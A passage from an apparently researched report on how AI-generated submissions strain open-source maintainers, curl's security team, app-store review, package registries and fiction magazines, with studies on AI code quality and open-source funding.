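| Use AI reviewers as a first filter | High | 48% |
| Judge the contributor's plan before the code | High | 43% |
| Verify identity or require an endorsement | High | 39% |
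| Share the sorting of submissions among more people | High | 34% |

Support for a remedy falls as the effort it takes rises, which is understandable for volunteers with too much to read. The two most popular remedies require no judgement from the maintainer. Invitation systems get a lot of attention but rank second from last. The respondents came from the researchers' contacts and the 294 projects they had studied, so the survey may not represent small projects. It also asked what people would probably do, so it doesn't show which remedies work.

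*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) found that 45 per cent of agent pull requests were merged when only AI reviewers had commented on them, compared with 68 per cent when only people had. Authors also abandoned more of the pull requests that had only AI comments. But maintainers probably give their time to the more promising submissions, which may explain more of the difference than the AI reviewers' comments do.

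### Where would the next maintainers come from?

Rahman and colleagues cite a study from before generative AI which found that casual contributors were 49 per cent of the people contributing to popular GitHub projects but made only 1.7 per cent of the changes. A project that turned them away would therefore lose very few changes at first.

Shutting out newcomers harms a project later, because regular contributors and maintainers usually start as strangers with a small fix. Afroz and colleagues describe a "rigidity trap" in which a project protects its reviewers by excluding newcomers, looks healthy for several years, and then has nobody to replace the maintainers who leave. Robles and German (2026) found in *You can contribute if you* that projects' reasons for regulating AI include preserving a way for newcomers to learn.

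AI may be disrupting part of that path even in projects that still welcome newcomers. Google Summer of Code, which has paired newcomers with mentors in more than 1,000 open-source organisations since 2005, depends partly on former participants who return as mentors. According to *Mentorship, Interrupted* (2026), AI helped the programme's mentors with introductions, coordination and first reviews, but overall it disrupted mentoring more than it helped. One reason, according to mentors quoted by Afroz and colleagues, is that a beginner's mistakes used to show them what to teach, whereas AI-written code hides what the beginner has misunderstood. One mentor said it felt like "free work for robots".

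So far the rigidity trap is a prediction. In data from Afroz and colleagues, newcomers had fewer pull requests merged in 2025, but nobody has yet shown that fewer of them become maintainers, and a drop could take years to appear. In an older survey cited by Rahman and colleagues, about 30 per cent of people whose pull requests had failed said the experience had discouraged them.

A middle course is to ask newcomers for evidence that they have engaged with the project. Afroz and colleagues suggest asking why the change is needed and which alternatives the contributor tried, because someone who did the work can answer in a few minutes. The reviewers whom Rahman and colleagues surveyed put more weight on how a newcomer takes part in the current review than on their profile or past reputation, so such questions fit what many of them already do. But if reviewers judge only the written answers,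 these could become another signal that AI makes easy to produce, as happened with freelancers' application letters.

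## Do better models end the problem? The case of security reports

At the software project curl, better models ended most of the false security reports, but the true reports that followed have given the maintainers even more work. The program moves data over the internet, and phones, cars, televisions and game consoles all contain it. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has published figures on its security reports at every stage, so curl is close to a natural experiment, though a messy one because the team changed its rules several times while AI models were improving.

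A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker could use to do harm. People report suspected ones to curl mostly through HackerOne, a website that handles such reports for companies and software projects. According to *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025), someone on the seven-person security team usually replies within an hour. Several members then work out whether the claim is true and whether it matters, which takes hours to days. If they confirm a vulnerability, they rate its severity as low, medium, high or critical, fix it and publish it with a CVE number, which identifies it in a worldwide public catalogue.

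### From false reports to true ones

In 2019, curl began paying for confirmed vulnerabilities, from $500 for a low-severity one to $10,000 for a critical one. Stenberg estimated that about one report in six used to be real (Brockmeier, 2026, *Open source security in spite of AI*).

Slop was a small nuisance at first. In *[Daniel's week] December 20, 2024*, Stenberg estimated that about 7 per cent of submissions were slop and roughly the same share were valid, with about two reports arriving each week. He has since said that 15 to 16 per cent of reports in 2024 were valid, so the lower figure for valid reports may cover only the last months of that year.

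In May 2025, a reporter claimed to have found a flaw in how curl handles HTTP/3, a protocol for loading web pages. The report included an apparent working demonstration and debugger output, but the function it blamed did not exist and the output was fake. Stenberg wrote that month, in a post Willison reproduced, that the team had not yet seen one valid report made with AI help. According to his post *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), by early July about 20 per cent of the year's submissions were slop and only about 5 per cent had proved genuine.

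The maintainers tried asking reporters whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. They also banned people who sent slop, though they could open new accounts. Stenberg's emails of 13, 20 and 27 December 2025 record 27 reports in three weeks, two of which were real. In slides from early 2026, Stenberg estimated that 30 to 70 per cent of submissions were slop, but warned that the exact rate was hard to assess.

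curl closed its bounty programme on 1 February 2026, after 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards, according to the technology news site The Stack. It also moved its reports from HackerOne to GitHub, but returned on 1 March because GitHub's tools did not suit the team. The rewards did not come back.

Reports from March onwards were very different. In April, Stenberg wrote that slop was no longer a problem, that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and that 15 to 16 per cent were confirmed vulnerabilities. Almost all showed signs of AI use. By late May, the team was receiving more than one a day. Stenberg wrote in an email on 12 June that 18 confirmed vulnerabilities were waiting for the next release, up from 13 a week earlier.

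The exhausted curl team accepted no reports in July, a break it announced as the *curl summer of bliss* (2026). The maintainers expected a backlog when they reopened on 3 August. At the spring rate, about 30 reports would have built up, but in an email on 8 August, Stenberg counted only seven that week, one of them valid. He wrote in *What the bliss taught us* (2026) that other security teams he belongs to saw no slowdown in July. People probably kept looking for bugs, and may have turned to other projects.

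The lull lasted a few weeks. In an email on 5 September, Stenberg wrote that there was a long queue again, mostly from Aisle, a company that makes AI tools for finding security flaws. In another on 24 October, he wrote that the team had received about ten reports a day for several days that month. From 26 October, the team asked people to report low and medium vulnerabilities openly on GitHub, where anyone can help assess them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, accepted that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit a flaw before users get the fix.

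### Anthropic's 45 findings

On 5 November, curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email from OSS Scanner, a service that Anthropic runs to check important open-source projects. The curl team had signed up for it. Anthropic rated one of the findings medium and the rest low. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gave the team's verdicts:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
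| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Wrong | 1 |

The wrong finding had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it was meant to prevent. But 41 of the 45 findings pointed to something that needed fixing, and 11 of the bugs were still unfixed on 18 November. Most were theoretical problems that no user had run into. The share of confirmed vulnerabilities, 11 per cent, was lower than in spring partly because the team had become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability.

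### What one confirmed vulnerability costs

In July 2025, Stenberg estimated that each report took three or four people between half an hour and three hours each. The table assumes 3.5 people spending one hour each, so the reading time per confirmed vulnerability is 3.5 hours divided by the share of reports that are valid.

| Period | Reports a week | Valid | Hours per confirmed vulnerability | Hours a week |
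|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 2 | 7% | 50 | 7 |
| First half of 2025 | 2 | 5% | 70 | 7 |
| Three weeks in December 2025 | 9 | 7% | 47 | 32 |
| Spring 2026 | 7 | 15.5% | 23 | 25 |
| Anthropic's scan, November 2026 | 45 in one batch | 11% | 32 | 158 in total |

By spring 2026, the curl team spent about a third as much time reading reports for each confirmed vulnerability as in early 2025. That was close to the 21 hours it spent when one report in six was real. But the weekly workload was more than three times as high. A full week at October's peak of ten reports a day would take 245 hours, or 35 for each of the seven team members, most of whom don't work on curl full-time.

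These estimates probably make the later periods look better than they were. Stenberg (2026) noted in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, a set of slides from October, that better reports take longer to assess. If a report in spring 2026 took three times as long as one in early 2025, each confirmed vulnerability took as much assessment time as before. Length is one reason. The longest report in the last week of December 2025 ran to 736 lines, far more than it needed. curl's disclosure policy now asks people to explain the problem briefly in their own words.

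However, many reports that don't describe a vulnerability now have some value. Of the 415 reports that curl had received under the bounty programme by January 2024, about a third described a vulnerability or an ordinary bug. In 2026, before Anthropic's scan, close to 60 per cent did.

### Why did the false reports stop?

Stenberg suspected that money was drawing people in, and a reward of $500 or more does make a low-effort report worth trying. In an email of 12 February, he said submissions had fallen after the bounty ended, but the team had changed platforms at the same time, and some slop still arrived through GitHub. His first impression was that ending the bounty might not make much difference.

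Removing the reward may have discouraged some people who sent slop, but it cannot explain the increase in valid reports. The number of reports doubled and the share that were valid tripled, so there were about six times as many confirmed vulnerabilities a week, all reported without pay. In 2025, Stenberg had worried that ending the bounty would drive away skilled researchers. If it did, other people using AI tools more than replaced them.

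Better models explain both changes, and good AI findings had appeared before the bounty closed. In mid-December 2025, AI tools had found all three vulnerabilities awaiting publication, while other people were still sending slop. The tools were also becoming more accurate. Stenberg's email of 17 October 2025 describes 809 possible problems flagged by Aisle and a similar tool, ZeroPath, of which about 15 per cent were real. In Anthropic's scan a year later, 91 per cent of the claimed vulnerabilities were real. The comparison is rough because the earlier list covered possible problems of any kind.

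Much of the improvement probably came from reproducers, small programs that trigger a reported flaw. Writing one used to be a difficult part of a researcher's job, but now it takes "just a prompt or two", as Stenberg (2026) put it in *ignore the slop*. A maintainer can run the reproducer instead of searching the code for a flaw that may not exist. The sender, or the sender's AI, can also run it first and drop the claim if nothing happens. The fake HTTP/3 report came with a demonstration too, so a reproducer is only useful if somebody runs it.

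Screening by HackerOne is the least convincing explanation. Slop had been getting through the same website for years, and one of the slop reports in December 2024 came from an account with an unusually high reputation score there. HackerOne could be responsible only if it had started screening much more effectively around March 2026, and Stenberg mentions no such change when he explains the return to the site.

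Slop has not disappeared completely. Stenberg's email of 14 August mentions a researcher whose AI had badly misled him, and whom the team banned.

### Is curl typical?

curl had an unusually bad time in 2025. Its reports rose sharply while those of other open-source projects with bounties on HackerOne, such as Ruby and Rails, stayed mostly flat or fell slightly. Bounties were not the only cause of slop, though. At Stenberg's talk in February 2026, which Brockmeier covered, a member of the audience described a 600 per cent rise in reports at a project that had never paid for them.

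The flood of good reports in 2026 was much more widespread. When Stenberg asked on the social network Mastodon whether other projects had seen the same trend, people from 27 projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system), said they had. The poll was informal, and people with a problem were more likely to answer. But Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, also noticed less slop and more valid reports, according to *AI slop got better, so now maintainers have more work*. In his email of 26 June, Stenberg wrote that the encryption library wolfSSL, like most open-source projects, was struggling with the same flood. curl's decision to stop paying could not have changed what people sent to the kernel or wolfSSL, so the spread to other projects is the best evidence that better models were the main cause.

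The new reports also include many duplicates, because different people run the same tools on the same code. Stenberg noticed that duplicates had become far more detailed than reports people would have written independently. The team still has to spend time recognising each one. Large projects such as the Linux kernel should receive even more duplicates, since more people are likely to scan their code.

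Fixing bugs is also slower than finding them. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to its Mythos model. The security newsletter Risky Business reported that in the first six weeks, Anthropic and its partners found 23,019 vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. People had confirmed more than 1,500 of the serious ones, but only about one in fifteen of those, almost 100, had patches.

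curl is less typical in how minor its vulnerabilities are, probably because people have examined its code so thoroughly. Even so, an Anthropic researcher reported a serious one in September 2026. In rare conditions, it could let a malicious server run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file. It was curl's first high-severity vulnerability since 2023, and a team that ignored AI-assisted reports would have missed it.

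### Good reports can still be too many

Stenberg rejects the word "slop" for these reports because they are mostly accurate, even if they are far too long. He also argues that the team can't ignore them, since a real vulnerability puts users at risk no matter how someone found it.

Filtering out bad reports doesn't reduce the time each good one takes. If a team gets more good reports than it can read, the project needs more reviewers, fewer submissions or stricter criteria for which reports are worth its time.

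The curl team has tried all three, by handling minor reports in public, closing for July and becoming stricter about low-severity vulnerabilities. In October it also limited each contributor to two open pull requests. Reporters who disagree with the stricter standard can appeal to the organisation that oversees CVE numbers, which limits how far the team can enforce it.

The supply of bugs might eventually run out, unlike the supply of essays or songs. In *Approaching zero bugs?* (2026), Stenberg suggested watching the age of newly found vulnerabilities. If the tools had found nearly all the old ones, new reports would mostly concern recent code. By late April, neither the age of these vulnerabilities nor the rate of bug fixes had started to fall. Minor problems may take much longer to run out, because AI tools can keep trying combinations of curl's many options that nobody uses in practice.

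### Where there is no cheap test

Security reports improved so much partly because a claimed flaw is easy to test. Before any person reads a report, an AI can run the reproducer and see whether it triggers the flaw. This test is much less useful for deciding whether a bug matters. Anthropic's scanner classed 45 findings as vulnerabilities, and the curl team agreed on five. In Bichler and Gopal's terms, the tools have become good at avoiding flawed work but still produce plenty of work that is sound but trivial.

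Most writing has no equivalent of a reproducer. Readers have to check a travel guide's facts one at a time, and checking a claim about history may require a visit to an archive. Running a scientific paper's code can test part of it, but repeating a medical trial may require new patients. Short stories, songs and pictures mostly make no claims to test, so better models can make them more polished without making it any quicker to find the good ones.

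## What has cheap code done to software products and the funding of open source?

Tests can show that a program works, but not that anyone wants it. In the first half of 2026, Apple's App Store gained twice as many new apps as it had a year earlier, while downloads barely rose. AI-written code seems to need more bug fixes than code written by people, though researchers disagree about how many more. Newer models write safer code. AI agents use open-source libraries without visiting the websites where some of the libraries' authors earned their income.

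### Twice as many apps, hardly any more downloads

*The Vibe Coding Effect?* (Tilley, 2026) reports estimates from the research firm Sensor Tower that the yearly number of new apps in the App Store fell by 48 per cent between 2016 and 2024, then rose by 30 per cent in 2025 to nearly 600,000. Vibe coding means building software by telling an AI what the software should do, with little or no coding by hand.

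Sensor Tower counted 235,800 new apps in the first quarter of 2026, up 84 per cent on a year earlier. *The number of new apps released in the App Store grew 30%* (Sellers, 2026) gives about 560,000 for the first half, double the year before. That implies about 324,000 in the second quarter, 2.1 times as many as in the same quarter of 2025, so growth was accelerating. Estimates from Appfigures, a rival data firm, are lower. Its *The App Store Just Logged Its Biggest Release Year* (2025) put growth in 2025 at 24 per cent, and *Coding Agents Are Reshaping the App Store* (MacStories, 2026) relays its figure of 60 per cent for the first quarter of 2026.

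Professional developers drove the previous boom, which peaked in 2016. According to TechSpot (2026), most of the growth now comes from people with little or no coding experience.

Downloads rose by only 2 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026* (Mendes, 2026). If new apps still attract the same share of downloads, the average new app now gets about half as many as before. The total doesn't show whether the new apps sit unused or take users from older ones. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) similarly found moderately more new apps across four large app marketplaces but no rise in total usage. According to MIT Sloan's summary of the study, the researchers think most of the extra apps have few users or none.

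Demirer and colleagues blame a weak link in production. AI speeds up coding, but people still have to test the product, polish it and find out what customers want. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. In a standard production formula that weights the two equally, doubling AI's contribution would raise output by 21 per cent, and unlimited AI with the same human effort would raise it by only 26 per cent.

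An app with few downloads isn't necessarily slop. Someone who builds a chore-list app for their family needs only a few downloads, but if they publish it in the store, it still adds to the review queue.

### Apple's review queue

In June 2026, Apple said it was receiving more than 1,000 app submissions an hour, according to *Apple needs a better solution for the App Store's vibe coding flood* (Burkhardt, 2026). That is nearly eight times the rate of new app releases, so most submissions are probably updates or repeat attempts. *App Store review times are being dragged down* (Mobilegamer.biz, October 2026) reports that several small and medium-sized game studios said App Store approvals that used to take a day or two now sometimes took weeks. Google Play's reviews had not slowed in the same way. The studios spoke anonymously, so it is hard to tell how common the delays are.

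The available figures on rejections predate the boom. In 2024, Apple rejected more than 320,000 submissions because they were spam, copied other apps or were misleading, according to *The App Store is booming again, and AI may be why*. Sensor Tower's figures show about 460,000 new apps that year.

App stores reject many apps for reasons that have little to do with quality. Caddora's *17 App Store and Google Play rejections in three months* (2026) is one developer's log of rejections of apps he built with AI. Seven of the 13 App Store rejections concerned the name, words or pictures in the store listing. Google Play held up another app because it requires new personal accounts to keep 12 testers in a trial for 14 days. Finding 12 testers takes about as much effort however quickly the developer wrote the app, so the rule works a little like a costly signal.

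### More packages

Programmers also share packages, ready-made code for use in other programs, mainly through the registries npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. In March 2026, *So where are all the AI apps?* (Gallagher and Dimmendaal, 2026) found no dramatic jump in PyPI packages after ChatGPT's release. By May, people were publishing 30 per cent more package versions a week than in 2025, according to *PyPI packages are increasing rapidly* (2026). That count includes updates to existing packages, so it doesn't contradict the earlier finding.

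Socket's *AI has taken over open source* counts only npm packages with at least 100 downloads a week, to leave out dead and fake ones. The number of these packages created each month had climbed to about 3,000 by mid-2025, then rose sharply. Socket sells security tools for open-source code, and its filter makes recent months look higher relative to earlier ones, because automated scanners download new packages and abandoned older packages drop out of the count.

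*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) found that the number of new public code repositories rose 67 per cent in a year. A GitHub search found 16.5 million commits (saved changes in a project's history) credited to an AI tool in September 2026, about 20 times as many as a year earlier. According to the paper, such counts do not show how much extra usable software people made.

### Is the code worse?

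Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked every line of code added to 182 open-source projects between May 2025 and May 2026. They recorded whether a later commit changed or removed each line, and why. Agents' lines were about as likely to change as people's. The estimated rate was 11 per cent higher for agents, but the data fit anything from 15 per cent lower to 45 per cent higher.

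The reasons for the changes differed. Corrections, mostly bug fixes, were made to agents' lines at a rate 49 per cent higher than to people's, though that figure is also uncertain, with an interval of 5 to 112 per cent. The absolute gap was small, with bug fixes altering 4.0 per cent of agents' lines and 2.7 per cent of people's within 180 days. Agents also introduced 1.5 times as many serious security warnings per line as people did. The upkeep that agents' code needed, relative to people's, was higher in projects that merged more changes without review, which suggests that maintainers who skip review spend some of the saved time on upkeep later.

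Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, tested how much such results depend on researchers' choices by analysing 854,139 lines of code from 215 projects in 88 ways. Code from agents that a person supervises, mostly GitHub's Copilot, almost never looked worse than human code and often lasted longer. The results for Devin, an agent that works on its own, were less clear. Its code changed sooner than human code in 15 of 22 analyses that treated every line as independent. But lines in the same project tend to change together, and when the researchers accounted for this, only 3 of the 22 analyses still showed a difference, no more than chance would produce.

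The 49 per cent figure is also less reliable than it looks. When the team applied Xia and Miller's design to its own data, the result on corrections depended on how it identified bug-fix commits. Simple keyword rules matched human judgement poorly, while language models matched it about as well as two people match each other. Xia and Miller used rules first and a language model for unclear cases.

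Code can also last because nobody works on it. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) found that people changed agent-made files less often than human-made ones, but could not rule out that this was because few people used or understood the agents' files. People did about 83 per cent of the maintenance on those files.

Studies of whole projects before and after they adopt AI tools find longer-lasting problems. In *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), projects that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, worked faster only for the first two months. Warnings from automated code checkers rose 30 per cent and stayed high, and complexity, a measure of how hard the code is to follow, rose 42 per cent. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) found that projects new to AI made 36 per cent more commits after they adopted agents. Projects that already used AI editors did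 not clearly speed up, and their code became 43 per cent more complex. Neither study found a significant rise in duplicated code.

These results seem to clash with *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026), which found that AI-written functions, the small units that make up a program, have about half the lines and half the branching of human ones. Both could be true if agents write many more functions, or write worse ones when fitting them into a large existing program. In the same study, human-written C code had more of the severe security problems than AI-written C code.

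Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, ran automated checkers on code before and after each of 302,579 AI-written commits. About 9 per cent of the commits introduced at least one problem. Nearly nine in ten of these problems were "code smells", such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain but don't break it. The AI tools removed slightly more smells than they added, but added about 1.5 times as many security problems as they removed. Some of the other problems did break code. In Intel's librealsense project, for example, Copilot replaced a number with a named constant that it never defined, and the bug lasted more than three weeks.

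By the end of the study, 22.7 per cent of the problems were still there. The share was almost the same for problems less than three months old as for those more than nine months old, so maintainers probably fix problems early if they fix them at all. The study has no comparison with human commits, so it can't show whether 9 per cent is unusually high.

### Are newer models safer?

*Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a finding by Veracode, a company that sells security testing, that 45 per cent of AI code samples failed security tests and that newer models did no better. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) reports a more hopeful result from 32 models in seven families, with three generations of each family. The models wrote 380,800 short programs for 119 tasks, each with a security trap that the instructions did not mention. The researchers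 measured the share of programs that worked but failed the security test.

For OpenAI's flagship models, that share fell from about 30 per cent with GPT-4o to 13 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol. Google's models improved much less, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was still at 28 per cent. In every family, the newest models wrote secure, working code more often than the oldest ones. But none eliminated the problem, and some new models failed on weaknesses that their predecessors had handled well.

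The security of the code depended heavily on the libraries that the models used. In tasks that involved checking a digital signature, 73 per cent of the working Go programs were insecure, but only 4 per cent of the Python ones. The Python library requires a program to specify which algorithm to accept before it will read a signed token, so almost every program specified one, which made the code safer.

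### If agents do the visiting, who pays the author?

Koren, Békés and colleagues (2026) argue in *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* that AI could shrink the supply of free libraries while making each one more useful. Developers earn little directly from free software, but it can bring them a reputation, job offers, consulting work or sales of paid extras, mostly because users visit their websites, read the instructions and report bugs. When an AI agent picks and installs a library, the user may never learn its name.

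Their economic model works as follows:

1. A developer pays to build a library before knowing how good it will be. A few turn out to be excellent and most do not.
2. Publishing costs extra, for packaging, instructions and upkeep, so the developer publishes only if the expected reward covers it. The reward is the number of users times the reward per user.
3. Each user picks a library, then uses it either directly or through an AI. The share who use AI is v = ζ^θ / (1 + ζ^θ), where ζ is how productive the AI route is compared with direct use, and θ is how readily people switch. With θ at 3, half of users choose AI when the two routes are equally good, and 70 per cent do when AI is a third better.
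4. AI also makes new libraries cheaper to build, because developers build them out of existing ones.
5. Only direct users reward the author, so the average reward per user falls to 1 − v of its old level.

The outcome depends on whether AI's savings in step 4 outweigh the lost reward in step 5. The table uses the paper's formulas and preferred values, with 70 per cent of use going through AI.

| Outcome | Only developers use AI, and authors' rewards hold up | Users rely on AI too, and only direct users reward authors |
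|---|---|---|
| Libraries started | +16% | −74% |
| Libraries published | no change | −70% |
| Average quality of published libraries | +5% | −5% |
| Benefit to users | +5% | −36% |

In the second case, AI makes each library about 49 per cent more useful, but users are worse off because there are far fewer libraries. The cost of building a library falls by only 12 per cent, which does not make up for a 70 per cent fall in reward. The reward per user could fall by at most 11 per cent without reducing the number of developers building libraries. People who use libraries through AI would then have to bring in at least 84 per cent as much as direct users do.

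### How well does the model fit?

The best-known case is Tailwind CSS, a free toolkit for styling web pages. Koren and colleagues show that its downloads kept rising while public questions about it declined. Tailwind's creator said that traffic to its documentation had fallen by about 40 per cent since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80 per cent. Koren and colleagues also cite a study of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, where activity fell by about 25 per cent within six months of ChatGPT's release, relative to similar sites whose users had limited access to ChatGPT.

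Lost visits seem to explain only part of Tailwind's fall in revenue. If the two falls cover the same period, each remaining visit brought in about a third as much money as before. Had sales simply followed visits, revenue would have dropped by only 40 per cent. Tailwind's maker sells ready-made page designs, and an AI can produce something similar on request. The model leaves out this competition from AI, and sending visitors back to the site would not remove it.

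The model's results also depend heavily on the assumption that publishing costs stay the same. AI can write instructions and prepare packages, so those costs may be falling. If they fell by 70 per cent, the same percentage as the reward, the same formulas give no change in the number of published libraries and no loss to users. The average library would be about a third worse, but AI would compensate by making each one easier to use. The growth in new packages fits this more optimistic version better, because the original predicts no growth in published libraries even in the short run. But publishing costs include upkeep, and AI has added to that work at curl.

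An agent can also write a small function itself instead of installing a library for it. Doing so would reduce demand for small libraries even if their authors were well paid, but the model does not account for this.

Koren and colleagues acknowledge that not all funding depends on visits. They cite a survey estimate that organisations contribute $7.7 billion a year to open source, mostly as employees' working time. But if people who use libraries through AI brought in nothing, 84 per cent of authors' income would have to come from sources that don't depend on visits to keep the same number of developers building libraries. The researchers judge that many projects are far below that. Large infrastructure projects with corporate sponsors are therefore probably safer than an independent author who sells extras through a website. *Artificial Intelligence in Open Source Software Engineering* (2026),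 a literature review, found little long-term evidence on how AI changes open-source communities.

Koren and colleagues' most detailed proposal is that AI companies share subscription revenue with authors according to how often agents use their libraries, much as Spotify pays musicians. AI tools already record which packages they load. But paying by use would also reward anyone who could trick agents into installing a worthless package, so the usage data would need auditing, as the researchers propose. They also suggest grants, sponsorship and paid licences for companies.

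### Prices, home-made tools and support

Tailwind lost income while its free product grew more popular, but one company's experience can't establish what is happening to software prices generally. The evidence that customers now build tools instead of buying them is indirect. *The Customer Is the Builder* counted about 1.1 million public files named AGENTS.md, which hold instructions for coding agents. That count indicates how widely people use agents, but not whether anyone cancelled a subscription as a result. Private tools don't appear in app stores or public repositories, so public counts could miss most of this change.

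Flat usage totals in the app stores suggest dilution, with more sellers competing for about the same number of downloads. That should lower the prices of simple apps that are easy to copy, but neither Demirer and colleagues' abstract nor the Sensor Tower estimates include prices.

Testing, support and a trusted name should become more valuable if human effort is the bottleneck. In the production formula used earlier, where AI and human effort start with equal weight, doubling AI's contribution raises the human share of the product's value from 50 to 89 per cent. Selling support is already a large business in open source. Koren and colleagues cite a market research firm's estimate that large companies accounted for more than 69 per cent of the market for open-source services in 2022. These companies can pay for help with a free program even if their developers never visit its website.

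## How have magazines, journals and Wikipedia coped with machine-written submissions?

In February 2023, the American science fiction magazine Clarkesworld received so many AI-written stories that it had to stop taking submissions until March. It still reads work from anyone, although this takes its editor a lot of time. Several other magazines unknowingly published AI stories in 2026. Scientific conferences and archives have tightened their rules, and Wikipedia's volunteers banned AI-written article text in March 2026.

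### A separate queue for suspicious stories

Clarkesworld ordinarily receives about 1,100 stories a month (Chicago Review of Books, 2024). Its editor, Neil Clarke, had long dealt with occasional plagiarists who wanted the fee without doing the work, and ChatGPT gave them an easier method. By mid-February 2023, 38 per cent of that month's submissions had led to bans, Clarke (2023) reported in *A Concerning Trend*. He closed submissions on 20 February, when more than 50 arrived before noon. Magazines that paid well and took stories all year suffered most, because websites promoting writing as a way to make money steered people towards them.

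Clarkesworld now gets more submissions than it did before the flood of machine-written stories. Clarke counted 14,805 in 2025, or about 1,230 a month, which was roughly 130 a month more than in 2024 (*2025 Clarkesworld Submission Stats*, 2026). Stories he suspected of AI help or AI translation also rose by roughly 130 a month, so they may account for the whole increase. These totals exclude AI stories that led to a ban.

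In a May 2025 post, Clarke explained how he screens for machine-written submissions. Software he wrote checks each story on arrival and sends suspicious ones to a queue that only he reads, not the slush readers who make the first selection from unsolicited stories. He keeps the software's criteria secret and changes them regularly, since spammers would adapt to them. He bans an author only when he is certain that a model wrote the story or that the author plagiarised it. If he is only 99 per cent sure, he rejects the story and flags the author for closer scrutiny next time. When the software is wrong, he moves the story back to the main queue, and Clarkesworld has published some of these stories.

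This screen has added substantially to Clarke's work, whereas most screens save time by dropping items unread. It protects the attention of everyone else on the team, which was overwhelmed in 2023. An honest author whose story lands in the wrong queue loses at most a couple of weeks. With the screen in place, the magazine has got through surges of submissions much worse than the one that forced it to close to them. Liptak (2026) counted 241 issues by the magazine's twentieth anniversary in October, in *How Clarkesworld Magazine has endured for two decades*.

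The submissions are getting harder to judge. Early AI stories were written entirely by models and came mostly from outside the United States. Many are now only partly AI-written, and the United States is the largest source. Even the best detectors struggle with mixed text, and Clarke rejects doubtful cases without spending long on them.

### The stories that got through

Clarke wrote in 2025 that AI fiction was nowhere near the standard his magazine expects. By 2026, some of it was good enough for other editors to buy. In July, Translunar Travelers Lounge (2026), a science fiction and fantasy magazine, removed a story from its February issue. Others in the field had accused the story's author of using AI and several pen names to sell stories to many magazines. Solarpunk Magazine had printed two stories in one issue under two of those names, and its editors concluded that one person had made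 both with AI. Swan Tower's *Fast Fiction and Avoiding AI* (2026) recounts that Bona Books, a small press, bought more than one AI-made story for an anthology. Apex Magazine also withdrew a story, according to Apex Book Company's *AI Statement*.

These stories don't fit the definition of slop well, because experienced editors read and liked them. The editors objected to where the stories came from and to the authors' dishonesty. Their experience also shows that a single story can reveal little about its origin. Solarpunk's editors credit the discovery to colleagues at several publications who gathered evidence about the author's work. This fits the argument that a detector is more reliable when it combines several samples from one source. Using several pen names makes those samples harder to gather.

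Suspected AI text has also appeared outside science fiction. *We Got Hosed* (2026), an apology the Martello Journal published on 3 December, describes an anonymous tip about a contributor who had recently won many awards. The tipsters' analysis of the contributor's work did not discuss anything the journal had printed. The editors did their own analysis and became very confident that they had published AI text. The contributor denies it, and the journal has not named them.

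The magazines Translunar Travelers Lounge, Solarpunk and Apex all refuse to use AI detectors. Translunar's editors now look for common signs of AI writing and check authors' publishing histories. Solarpunk's editors talk to authors about their craft, and they counted one author's refusal to provide notes or early drafts as evidence of AI use. Apex has decided not to ask for drafts. It is rewriting its guidelines and contracts, and will contact an author if suspicions arise after publication.

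The editors mainly object that detectors lead to false accusations, especially against people writing in a second language. This is partly out of date, because the best commercial detectors now almost never mistake human writing in English for AI writing, but that is less reassuring for a magazine that publishes translations. Solarpunk's editors also think it hypocritical to run stories through AI while forbidding authors to use it, and greater accuracy would not answer that objection. But by their account, the publishers who first raised concerns about this author had used detectors, so the magazines that refuse to use them benefited from other publishers' use.

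Drafts are weak evidence as well. A model can write notes and a rough version as easily as the finished story, and some honest writers have nothing to show. One Solarpunk reader commented that they never have an early draft because they plot and polish as they go.

Lesley Conner, the editor of Apex Magazine, wrote in its *Reality, Exhaustion, and AI*, published in October, that she felt she had to treat every author as a suspect. For the first time in 15 years of editing, she seriously questioned whether the job was worth doing. The easiest response is for editors to buy from writers they already know. Wildhouse Publishing (2026), a small press, noticed editors turning to this after the closures of 2023. Clarke had feared this from the start because it shuts out new and international writers.

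### When polished writing stopped being a good sign

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from three archives, posted between January 2018 and June 2024. To find AI use, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared how often each word appeared in the two versions. They classed a later abstract as AI-assisted if its mix of words was close enough to that of the rewrites. They dated each scientist's adoption of AI from the first such abstract, and compared the scientist's output before and after with that of similar scientists with no such abstracts.

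After researchers adopted AI, their output was 36 per cent higher on arXiv, which covers mainly physics, mathematics and computer science. It was 53 per cent higher on the biology archive bioRxiv and 60 per cent higher on SSRN, which covers social science and law. Authors with Asian names at Asian institutions gained the most, between 43 and 89 per cent, which makes sense if AI mainly saves effort for people who write in a second language.

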